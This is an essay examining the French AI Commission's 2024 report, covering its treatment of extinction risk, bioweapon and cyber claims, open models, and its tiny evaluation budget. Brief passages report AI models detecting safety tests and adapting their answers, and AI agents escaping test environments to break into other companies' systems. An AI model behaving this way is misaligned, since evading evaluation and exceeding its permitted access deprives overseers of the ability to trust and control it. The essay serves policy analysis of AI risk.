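# How France's 2024 AI Commission Report Treated the Risks of AI

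## The commission, its members and its report

*IA : notre ambition pour la France* is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government commission, delivered to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. The official English edition is *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024). The commission proposed public spending of about €5 billion a year for five years, mainly so that France and Europe would stop falling behind the United States and China. Its members also wrote that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity" and called an existential threat from later systems "still hypothetical".

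The dispute is about whether the commission ranked the dangers sensibly or dismissed existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. People who worry about this risk, many of them in AI safety (the research field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it), are mostly thinking of systems more capable than today's, so a sentence about today's AI does not address their concern. The commission also called for vigilance and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems. The French campaign group Pause IA still objected in a 96-page counter-report, and critics also pointed to the commercial interests of some of the commission's members.

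### France and the AI debate in 2023

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It gained a million users in five days, while Instagram took two and a half months and Netflix took three and a half years. Anne Bouverot, one of the commission's two chairs, gave these figures at a hearing before the French parliament's technology assessment office, recorded in OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). The commission's report also quoted two Ipsos surveys of French people. By the autumn of 2023, 55% said they were familiar with ChatGPT. In the other survey, from May and June 2023, 68% thought that AI development should pause.

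That spring, researchers and company heads set out the most serious worries in two short public texts. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In this debate, loss of control usually means, more specifically, that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

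The other text, which the commission later confused with the pause letter, was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) of 30 May, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

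Vanham and Gordon (2023), in *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, reported from Paris in June that President Macron wanted to "invest like crazy" in AI, while American AI executives were asking Washington for regulation.

Even so, France endorsed an official warning at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including France, and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended "issues of control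 relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, that falls short of extinction. The governments at Bletchley did not define "catastrophic" or mention extinction, so France's signature did not commit it to the view in the one-sentence statement. It did commit France to identifying such risks and building policies around them. France could just as easily cite the passage in the same text that favours "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.

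Meanwhile, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and foundation models had become the sticking point. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament and several member states wanted the law to cover these models directly. Macron told a start-up event in Paris on 17 November that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" (Manila Bulletin, *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation*, 2023). France, Germany and Italy then rejected binding rules for foundation models, which, according to Fortune (2023), threw the talks into disarray shortly before negotiators hoped to finish.

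The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) describes. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish model cards, which explain a model's capabilities and limits, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could add some later if developers broke the code. Macron was still objecting in Toulouse on 11 December, where he said the planned rules were "not a good idea" and could make Europe uncompetitive, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023).

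Within about three weeks, the French government endorsed two texts that differed on the source of AI risk. At Bletchley it agreed that catastrophic harm could stem from the capabilities of models, but in the joint paper it agreed that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems". The two views are compatible, since a dangerous capability does no harm until someone uses it or the system acts on it, but they lead to different laws. Concern about capabilities supports testing models before release, whereas a law about applications mostly binds the businesses that use them. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* dates France's business-friendly turn to late 2023, though Macron's enthusiasm in June suggests that it began earlier.

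### The mandate and the members

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne convened the commission on 19 September 2023 and gave it six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy. It was then called the generative AI committee (generative AI produces text, images, sound or code). Its job was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution".

In its press release for the occasion, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (2023), the French Prime Minister's Office listed the areas in which AI raised questions: ethics, the economy, productivity, work, the organisation of companies, and industrial and digital sovereignty. The list did not include catastrophic risk or loss of control. The office said France had to train more people, invest in innovation, and define rules for each sector to protect against abuses. Philippe Aghion, the other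 chair, said in the same release that the group would study growth, jobs and inequality, and how to close the gap with American and Chinese investment.

The commission's brief was economic, and it would be unfair to fault it for not writing at length about human extinction. But the commission says it "freely defined its program of work", and it chose to address whether people should be afraid of AI. It is therefore fair to examine how well it answered that question.

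These were the 15 members and the main post each held at the time:

| Member | Main post in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Professor of economics, Collège de France |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure (ENS) |
| Gilles Babinet | Co-chair, Conseil national du numérique (a state advisory council on digital policy) |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director, Google |
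| Alexandra Bensamoun | Professor of law; member of the culture ministry's copyright council |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer, Decathlon; co-chair of the OECD's AI expert group |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive, Dassault Systèmes (industrial software) |
| Luc Julia | Generative AI expert |
| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder, Mistral (a French AI developer) |
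| Cédric O | Consultant; former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director, PRAIRIE (a Paris AI research institute) |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary, CFDT Cadres (a managers' union) |
| Martin Tisné | Co-founder, Open Government Partnership |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

The posts come from the list that the French Prime Minister's Office released, with two adjustments. The list describes Aghion only as an economist who specialises in innovation; his chair at the Collège de France comes from *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a page by CASD, a French secure-data centre. The list calls Babinet president of the digital council, but Christine Lavarde, the senator who opened the OPECST hearing, called him co-chair. The list gives no employer for Julia or Varoquaux.

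At least five of the 15 members held posts at companies, and three of those (Barral, LeCun and Mensch) came from firms that build foundation models, a fact that later became central to the charge of conflict of interest. The commission also included researchers, a trade unionist and a specialist in copyright law, so its membership was broader than the big technology names suggest. But none of the official descriptions mentions AI safety. A chart in the report sorts the expertise of members and staff under five headings, none of them for safety or security: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international expertise. The count under each heading is between 22 and 25.

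### How the commission worked

Fifteen rapporteurs, the staff who prepare and draft a French commission's report, assisted the 15 members. Two of the rapporteurs, Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, held the title of general rapporteur. Members and rapporteurs met on Fridays at the Collège de France and held 23 plenary sessions between September 2023 and February 2024. The commission also reports receiving 200 unsolicited approaches from outsiders.

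The report's table of key figures lists 600 hearings, but elsewhere the report refers to hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders, and Bouverot told the OPECST members that the commission had heard more than 600 people. The figure probably counts people, and there may have been considerably fewer separate sessions. Either way, the consultation was large for less than six months' work.

About 7,000 members of the public contributed through Agora, a government app for consulting citizens. They chose to take part, so their answers can supply ideas and complaints but cannot measure national opinion. The Ipsos surveys are better evidence of that. They found majority support for a pause, which is in tension with the commission's call to speed up.

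Members served in a personal capacity and gave the text their "general approval", and the commission describes its recommendations as "a majority consensus". Readers therefore cannot assume that a particular member agreed with a particular sentence. LeCun or Salis-Madinier, for example, may have disliked a passage about risk and still approved the report as a whole. The commission also states that it reached its conclusions independently of the executive and of parliament, but this statement does not cover the members' independence from industry.

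### How the report is laid out

The English edition is dated May 2024 and runs to 126 pages. After a summary and an introduction to the technology, the commission takes up twelve questions in plain language, in a part headed "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". The first four are whether AI concerns the reader, whether we should be afraid of it, whether it will help us prosper, and whether it will create or destroy jobs. The next seven cover working conditions, art, the quality of information, whether France should build its own AI or spread AI made by others, the power of a few large players, the environment, and whether generative AI is a financial bubble. The last is whether to prepare for an AI "that's smarter than us".

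The chapters open with short answers for people who may read only the first lines, then give the argument and the qualifications. The chapter on prosperity, for instance, begins with "Without doubt", and the one on fear with "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant." The format suits a general audience, but it makes the short answers much easier to quote than the reasoning behind them, and both sides of the later dispute have had to deal with that.

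The commission's programme fills the other main part, "Humanism, sovereignty, responsibility". It covers training and public services, then money, computing power and data, and finally international governance, the evaluation of AI systems and competition policy. A closing table sets out 25 recommendations, each with a ministry in charge and a cost over five years. The English edition prints the same wording for numbers 18 and 19, so checking those two requires the French edition. Seven of the 25 are priorities, as SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre, notes in *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024). One of the 25 is a strategy in favour of open AI systems. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's parameters, the numbers it acquires in training.

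The report discusses existential risk most directly under two of the twelve questions, the one about fear and the one about an AI smarter than people. Together they take up about five pages, while the chapters on prosperity and on jobs have seven pages each.

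## Extinction, weapons and cyberattacks: the report's arguments

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission opens its chapter on fear with the prospect of extinction, then discusses trains, electricity and chatbot errors before returning to extinction in the last paragraph. The commission argues that no AI yet surpasses human intelligence at every task, let alone threatens humanity as a whole. Later systems might, but it considers that prospect hypothetical and says it may never arise. It also argues that new technologies have always frightened people, sometimes for no good reason, and that there will be many AI tools rather than one AI, so precautions should differ from tool to tool. It concludes that such prospects "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI", but that they do call for vigilance and that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

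### The warning the commission was answering

The chapter starts with a declaration from the spring of 2023 in which, the commission wrote, 60 AI experts and celebrities urged the world to take human extinction by "out-of-control AI" as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. This is recognisably the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from May, but the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's pause letter from March, which does not contain the sentence.

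The number matches neither text's signature count. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the New York Times, reported that more than 350 people had signed the extinction statement on the day it came out. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, by the Future of Life Institute's own count, and later passed 31,000. The phrase "out-of-control" appears in the pause letter, where it describes the race between AI laboratories, but not in the extinction statement, so the commission's drafters may have conflated the two texts.

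This small error doesn't affect the commission's argument, but it makes the warning look like the view of a few dozen people. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner at the French research agency CNRS, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose study of customer-service staff the commission relies on in its chapter on prosperity.

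More importantly, both texts were about future systems. The Center for AI Safety wrote explicitly of "the risk of extinction from advanced, future AI systems". The commission denied a claim that neither group had made when it wrote its sentence about today's AI.

Critics also accuse the commission of mockery. After remarking that people often highlight the most extreme risks, the commission adds, "The extinction of mankind is no mean feat!" In English, "no mean feat" praises an achievement, so the line reads as a joke. But the English edition is a translation, so the idiom is weak evidence of what the French drafters intended. They may only have meant that extinction is a big thing to warn about, which would explain the attention such warnings get. The summary is harder to read charitably because it contrasts the commission's reassurance with "the horror scenarios put forward by some", which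 makes the warning sound like fiction before the reader has seen any argument against it.

### From today's AI to a plan for years ahead

The commission was right that no AI surpassed people at every task in March 2024, and this is still true in late 2026. Leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones", according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But the commission's phrase "let alone" wrongly implies that an AI would have to surpass people at everything before it could endanger everyone. A system that was far better than people at hacking or designing viruses could do enormous harm, whether it acted alone or someone used it, even if it were incompetent at other tasks.

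A bigger problem is that the commission used different time horizons for AI's benefits and for extinction. It planned public spending over five years, estimated what AI could add to French GDP in 2034, and expected AI to support people "in every task" by the end of the decade. But its discussion of extinction began with the systems that existed at the time and set later ones aside as hypothetical.

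There is a fair reason to trust the commission's growth estimate more than warnings of extinction by AI: the estimate has precedents (electricity in 1920s Europe, digital technology in the United States around 2000), while extinction by AI has none. But the commission also counted on AI's capacity to generate new ideas, an effect that it called uncertain and difficult to quantify. It treated this possible gain as a reason to invest, even though it responded to the uncertain risk of catastrophe by recommending that France keep watch.

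"Hypothetical" means that something has not happened yet, which leaves open how likely it is. The commission gave no probability, even a rough one, and no reason to think that the threat would stay hypothetical. Governments routinely prepare for disasters they consider unlikely, because a large enough potential loss can justify precautions. A serious objection to this reasoning is that nobody has reliable odds for extinction by AI, and anyone can justify almost any policy by multiplying a guess by an enormous loss. The "alpha and omega" line may be meant to guard against that, but neither of the two texts treats extinction as the only priority. The extinction statement calls for "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and the pause letter also raises concerns about propaganda and lost jobs.

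The commission also compares fears about AI to the early fear that the speed of trains would blind passengers. That fear proved unfounded, it notes, but railway accidents were real and the authorities had to respond. It presents the majorities for a pause in AI development, in France as well as in the United States (74%) and China (79%), as the same kind of fear. The comparison supports the modest point that public fear of a new technology is poor evidence of danger, but it is a weaker answer to warnings from people who build the technology. The argument also depends mostly on the choice of trains as the comparison. Regulators could learn from each railway accident, which would be impossible after human extinction. The Center for AI Safety instead compared AI to nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the Future of Life Institute cited human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that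 can make a pathogen more dangerous) as technologies on which society had "hit pause".

The commission's remaining premise is that an AI tool for healthcare needs different precautions from one for online advertising. This is clearly correct for most of the harms it discusses. It works less well for foundation models, because many tools are built on the same few models, and a dangerous capability in a model is present whichever product uses it.

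Still, the conclusion is closer to the safety advocates' position than the chapter's opening "No" suggests. The pause letter had also called for oversight of highly capable systems and for independent audits. Whether the commission allotted enough money to evaluation is a separate question that depends on its recommendations.

Keeping watch, however, only works if the signs of danger come early and show up in tests. Neither is certain in late 2026. In July, a United Nations scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear "it may be too late to act on it" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Some models have also learned to tell safety tests from real use, according to Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the report of that name. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect such tests and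 adapt their answers, according to a December item in *AI safety*, from the news feed AIAIAI.FYI. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the evaluator learns little about what it will do afterwards.

### The three categories of risk

The commission sorts the dangers of AI into three categories:

- **Risks of imperfection** come from systems that work with probabilities and so make mistakes. The commission's example is an American lawyer to whom ChatGPT supplied fictitious court cases.
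- **Risks of malicious use** include cybercrime, disinformation, mass surveillance and weapons.
- **Systemic risks** affect society as a whole "and even" humanity as a whole. The commission discusses lost jobs and the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies here, and then existential risk.

A chart lists shorter entries under the categories, including "critical emergent behavior". AI researchers usually call a model's behaviour emergent when its developers did not aim for it, so the entry could cover loss of control, an AI that deceives its users, or something milder. The commission never explains the entry, though it may be the most important one for this debate.

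More than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio worked on the International AI Safety Report 2026, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It uses nearly the same three categories of risk as the French commission: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. But it puts "possible loss of control" under malfunctions, as IISD reports, alongside ordinary unreliability, which makes it a fault that engineers can look for. The closest equivalent in the commission's scheme is a remote prospect mentioned at the end of a paragraph about jobs and competition.

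### Weapons and the web search

The commission wrote that generative AI does not appear to make physical, chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search does. This is a testable claim about marginal risk, the danger a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

The commission's only source is an experiment by the American research institute RAND. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed large language models, which makes 12 teams in the main comparison. Every team had seven weeks and at most 80 hours of work per member.

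Eight specialists then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four of them on its biology and four on its operations. The overall score, viability, was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

With a geometric mean, a high score on one half cannot make up for a very low score on the other. One team scored 1.25 on biology and 4.50 on operations, and received 2.37 overall.

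Teams with a language model produced slightly worse plans on average, scoring 3.30 compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan in the main comparison counted as satisfactory.

This null result comes from a small sample and does not rule out a real effect. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about 1.2 points worse and 0.8 points better. That is a wide range when the average plan scores 3.5.

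Mouton and colleagues also found that the make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. They added three teams to one scenario. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and scored the lowest and third-lowest of all 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. However, fewer experts marked its plan, and its success came mostly from reading academic papers. One of the two models refused many questions, and its users went back to the search engine. The null result may therefore partly reflect the model's safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge, which complicates the commission's support for open models, since anyone can modify them.

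The commission's sentence goes further than RAND's experiment. It covers chemical and physical weapons, which RAND did not test, and it concerns producing weapons, whereas the teams only planned attacks. It also refers to generative AI in general, although the models tested dated from the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far those models were from being useful, and advised watching later ones. The commission suitably hedged the finding with "appear" but left out this advice.

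Five days after the commission delivered its report, Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither the RAND experiment nor a similar one by OpenAI was conclusive, because the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with more participants. OpenAI had reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, but critics pointed out that the result was not significant only because of a statistical correction.

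Later work suggests a greater risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long dialogues with three models from 2024. They judged the technical guidance accurate and concluded that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Such dialogues test what a model can explain, not what a novice could then do in a laboratory. More recently, RAND has warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may let people with little expertise operate specialised biological software.

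The 2026 international report takes a middle position that seems about right. It describes substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities raise the real-world risk, because producing such weapons involves practical barriers, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The commission's claim was defensible for the models that RAND tested, but there is now too much evidence against it to repeat it about current models.

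### Cybercriminals and defenders

The commission writes that "there is nothing to suggest" that AI will permanently change the balance between cybercriminals and the people who protect us from them, provided the protectors can adopt the same technology. It cites no study for this claim. It compares criminals who use generative AI for forgeries to the robbers who started using getaway cars a century ago.

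The words "permanently" and "provided" make the claim hard to refute. If attackers gain the upper hand for three years, that is not permanent, and if defenders fall behind, they could be said not to have taken up the technology. The underlying idea is sensible, because a tool that finds security holes helps whoever uses it first, and defenders can use it to fix their own software. But the outcome then depends on how quickly hospitals, town halls and small firms can adopt such tools, and the commission itself describes France as slow to adopt AI.

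The report's "nothing to suggest" no longer holds. AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to Fattahi. The 2026 international report presents growing evidence of real harm, including from cyberattacks, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. The American government now treats these abilities as a matter of national security. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it had Anthropic restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities, then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model. A government with early access to the models was therefore unwilling to assume that defenders would keep up, though none of this proves that attackers have won a lasting advantage.

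### An AI smarter than people

The commission asked in the last of its twelve questions whether to prepare for an AI "that's smarter than us", and its short answer was yes. It wrote that machines would surpass people in "many, many areas", gradually and over an uncertain period. It expected models to reason, do mathematics and handle video and voice, but robots to lag behind, because what is easy for people is often hard for machines.

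This has held up well as a forecast of capabilities, better than the chapter on fear. Fattahi notes that models had reached gold-medal performance in mathematics by February 2026. AI has since solved long-standing open problems in the subject.

The commission was confident that superiority "will not be sudden". Gradual change is reassuring if it is slow enough for people to notice and correct problems. RAND found that models were no help in planning a biological attack, and less than two years later Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could guide one. Such progress may be gradual from month to month and still be too fast for a five-year plan.

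The chapter also describes a dystopia in which information bubbles weaken democracy, workers feel out of place beside ever more competent machines, and a few companies take most of the value and part of France's sovereignty. These harms all come from how people and companies use AI or from its effects on the labour market. The machines always follow instructions, even though the chapter is about machines that surpass people. In its summary, the commission writes of "losing control of our future", but it means losing it to the United States and China.

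*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment under its own heading, alongside the evaluation of systems and of their effects on society. Researchers can now study incidents as well. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

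Those break-ins came nowhere near causing extinction, which remains as hypothetical as it was in 2024. But AI systems have now acted outside their developers' control, and the commission's reassurance has become harder to give. In July 2026, Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious ...", according to Xinhua.

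## Investment, open models and oversight: what the report recommended

The commission most wanted France to act on the danger of decline. It wrote that if American superiority in digital technology lasted, France and Europe would "run the risk of rapid economic decline". They would have few AI companies of their own, and their other companies would lose customers to competitors that made better use of AI. Relying on foreign suppliers would also weaken France's sovereignty. These concerns largely explain the commission's spending plan and its support for open models.

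### The risk of falling behind

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission used imperial China as an example of what happens to a country that holds back new technology. In the middle of the 17th century, GDP per person in China was only 10% to 20% lower than in Britain or France. China's rulers then turned against foreign trade and even ordered people on the southern coast to move 18 miles inland. Two centuries later, China's GDP per person was one-fifth of that in Europe's industrial countries, and by 1900 it was one-tenth. By then foreign powers were imposing unequal treaties on China.

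The comparison with China is a poor guide to the choice France faced in 2024. By the commission's account, China shut out foreign technology for generations, whereas the pause letter called for six months, during which people could have kept using existing tools. A pause that every country observed would not have put France behind. The commission has a better case against France slowing down alone while the United States and China carried on.

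The report's more recent evidence is stronger. Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per person grew by 29% in the United States and by 14% in France. The commission also found that sectors that make or heavily use digital technology explain almost all of the growth gap between the two countries from 1997 to 2006.

The commission used two earlier technologies to estimate how much AI could add to the French economy. If AI raises productivity as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, annual growth would rise by 0.8 percentage points. If it does as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual growth would rise by 1.3 points. After ten years, the economy would be about 8% or 14% larger than without AI, a gain the commission put at between €250 billion and €420 billion in 2034. It expected annual growth of 1.35% without AI, so only the higher estimate comes close to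 the doubling of growth that the summary presents as possible. The boost would end once the whole economy had adopted AI.

These figures are based on two precedents, and the real gain could easily fall outside the range. The drafting is also careless. Elsewhere the commission refers to a gain of €500 billion and 1.5 points of extra productivity a year as if it had already presented them, perhaps because they were left over from an earlier draft.

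Most of the estimated gain would come from using AI, whoever makes it. The commission accepted this, and wrote that France could not wait for European tools. The estimate therefore supports spending on training and adoption, but it does much less to justify a European chip industry. For that, the commission argued that France needs to understand the AI it uses in defence and energy, that foreign models carry foreign cultural references, and that France already had a digital trade deficit of at least €22 billion in 2019.

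Aghion expressed the worry about decline most bluntly at the OPECST hearing on 26 March 2024, when he told members of parliament that the great risk was that France would miss out on AI and lose influence in the world. Earlier in the hearing, he had said that countries that stayed out of past technological revolutions fell behind economically and ended up dominated geopolitically. He wanted AI to become a cause for national unity, like defence, that would survive changes of government.

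Members of parliament at the hearing asked about jobs, deepfakes, fraud, cyberattacks on local authorities, and AI's use of energy and water. Nobody brought up extinction or people losing control of AI systems. Senator Lavarde quoted the commission's line about losing control of "our future", but that line refers to competition between countries. Bouverot said society had noticed some of the risks of social networks too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

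The hearing lasted 95 minutes and had to cover the whole report, so the two chairs' silence on this is weak evidence of what they privately believed. None of the 13 members of parliament who spoke asked about it either.

### Where the €27.4 billion would go

The 25 lines of the commission's budget table add up to €27.4 billion over five years, or nearly €5.5 billion a year, slightly more than the headline figure of €5 billion.

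| Purpose | Recommendations | € million over five years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services, health and schools | 9–11 | 9,500 | 34.7% |
| Chips | 13 | 7,700 | 28.1% |
| Digital companies and business transformation | 12 | 3,600 | 13.1% |
| Use of AI tools in the economy | 20 | 2,600 | 9.5% |
| Education and training | 6–8 | 1,420 | 5.2% |
| Talent and, probably, public research | 18–19 | 1,035 | 3.8% |
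| Computing power | 14 | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| Governance and competition | 22, 23, 25 | 305 | 1.1% |
| Evaluation of AI systems | 24 | 15 | 0.05% |
| Everything else | 1–5, 15–17, 21 | 226 | 0.8% |

The label for talent and research is partly a guess because the wording of numbers 18 and 19 is duplicated. The commission also wanted to double public funding for AI research, which no other line seems to cover.

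Companies, chips and computing power together account for €12.3 billion, or 45% of the total. The commission wanted a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, and Aghion told OPECST members that €3 billion of this would be public money and €7 billion private.

The commission's proposed spending on chips still looks small next to what competitors spend. The American chip designer Nvidia spent €7.4 billion on research and development in 2023, almost as much as the commission proposed to spend on chips over five years. Alexandre Sabatou, a member of the National Assembly, cited that figure at the hearing and pointed out that Europe makes only 6% of the world's semiconductors.

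Governance, including evaluation and competition policy, gets €320 million, about 1.2% of the plan. Nearly all of this is for diplomacy. The commission set aside €15 million for evaluation, which covers testing AI systems, and 820 times as much for companies, chips and computing power.

This ratio doesn't prove that the commission neglected safety, because chip-making needs factories, while testing mostly needs skilled people and some computing time. AI companies also pay for much of their own testing, and the EU has its own AI Office.

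The evaluation budget is more fairly compared with the other small items in the table. The commission proposed €20 million to train creative professions in AI, €35 million for infrastructure to bring AI developers together with holders of cultural data, and €60 million for AI in culture and the media. Each of these is more than the €15 million it proposed for evaluation. That comes to €3 million a year, which would employ perhaps 30 specialists at €100,000 each and leave nothing for computing power. This is very little for a capacity that the commission called "essential" in its chapter on fear. Bouverot also left evaluation out of the seven recommendations that she presented to the OPECST members as especially important.

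The purpose of the testing also changes. In the chapter on fear, the commission wanted to evaluate "the most advanced AI systems", but in recommendation 24 it asks for evaluation "as close as possible to usage". The faults it describes in the accompanying chapter include false answers, discrimination, leaks of confidential data and chatbots that threaten their users. Regulators need ways to measure these faults, but the chapter doesn't cover how to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or would resist correction.

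### Open models and marginal risk

The commission argued that supporting open models would bring transparency and competition "without causing specific risks". It concluded that open foundation models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones, which people can use only on the developer's terms. Two of its members worked for Meta and Mistral, which had both released partly open models.

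This is an argument about marginal risk, which depends on what one compares an open model with. On biological weapons, the commission compared AI models with a search engine and cited the RAND study, which had not compared open models with closed ones. On cyberattacks, it wrote that there was no evidence that open models were more dangerous, but cited no source for this. It also cited research showing that users can get round some of the safeguards in closed models. This narrows the gap between open and closed models, though a safeguard that some people can defeat may still stop many others.

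The commission conceded that open models worsen the problems of disinformation and fake sexual images, and wrote that they cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70%. But it argued that restricting the development of open models would "not reduce the risk", because models that could produce such content were already widely available online.

That reasoning only works for abilities that are already public. If thousands of people have downloaded a model that writes convincing propaganda, blocking another model of the same quality achieves little. The same can't be said of a stronger model, whose new abilities aren't yet available to the public. The commission drew a conclusion about open foundation models in general from what current models can do, and set no level of capability at which France should reconsider.

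A rule that compares each model only with the last one can also allow a large risk to build up in small steps. Suppose each new open model makes a type of attack 5% easier than the one before, and regulators accept every release because 5% is not much. After 20 releases, the attack is about 2.7 times as easy (1.05²⁰). Regulators can avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023.

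Open release is also very hard to undo. The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard or cut off a user, but the developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The American government's request that OpenAI limit the preview of GPT-5.6 made sense only because OpenAI had not released the model's parameters.

The commission still had good reasons to support open models. Outsiders can inspect them more thoroughly, and new companies can build on them instead of each training their own. But as open models get stronger, there is more reason to test them before release, when the developer can still decide against it. The commission partly recognized this, since recommendation 4 combines support for open models with "third-party inspection and evaluation capabilities". The budget table lists the cost of recommendation 4 as zero.

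### A world organisation and many French regulators

The commission counted at least fifty international initiatives on AI and found that none amounted to real governance, because they were scattered and not binding. It proposed a treaty to establish a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, assess the state of knowledge as the IPCC does for climate change, and choose priorities for projects of general interest.

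States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats in the organisation, and representatives of research, companies, territories, and private bodies that serve the general interest would hold the rest. The commission wanted companies included because they do so much AI research, but it did not want them to set the rules alone. It therefore suggested giving responsibility for standards to a largely independent body with strong guarantees of impartiality.

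Binding world standards would go further than anything governments agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain, and they would suit many safety advocates. The commission wanted to begin with a "coalition of like-minded countries", but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and most of the leading developers were American, so much would depend on whether the United States joined. The commission also said nothing about inspections or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Its account of earlier diplomacy suggests that catastrophe was not its main reason for wanting the organisation. It noted that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Bletchley, and presented France as the country that had also spoken up for AI's benefits.

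The commission also wanted an International Fund for Public Interest AI, separate from the organisation, with about €500 million a year. The fund would pay for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in areas such as health and the environment. Keeping it separate would prevent the body that set the standards from also handing out the money.

Within France, the commission preferred to leave supervision to the authorities that already knew each market and to give them shared testing resources. For example, an X-ray machine that contains AI is still a medical device and has to meet the rules for medical devices. The commission thought that giving the whole job to a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", would make the system less resilient and give the other regulators less reason to learn about AI.

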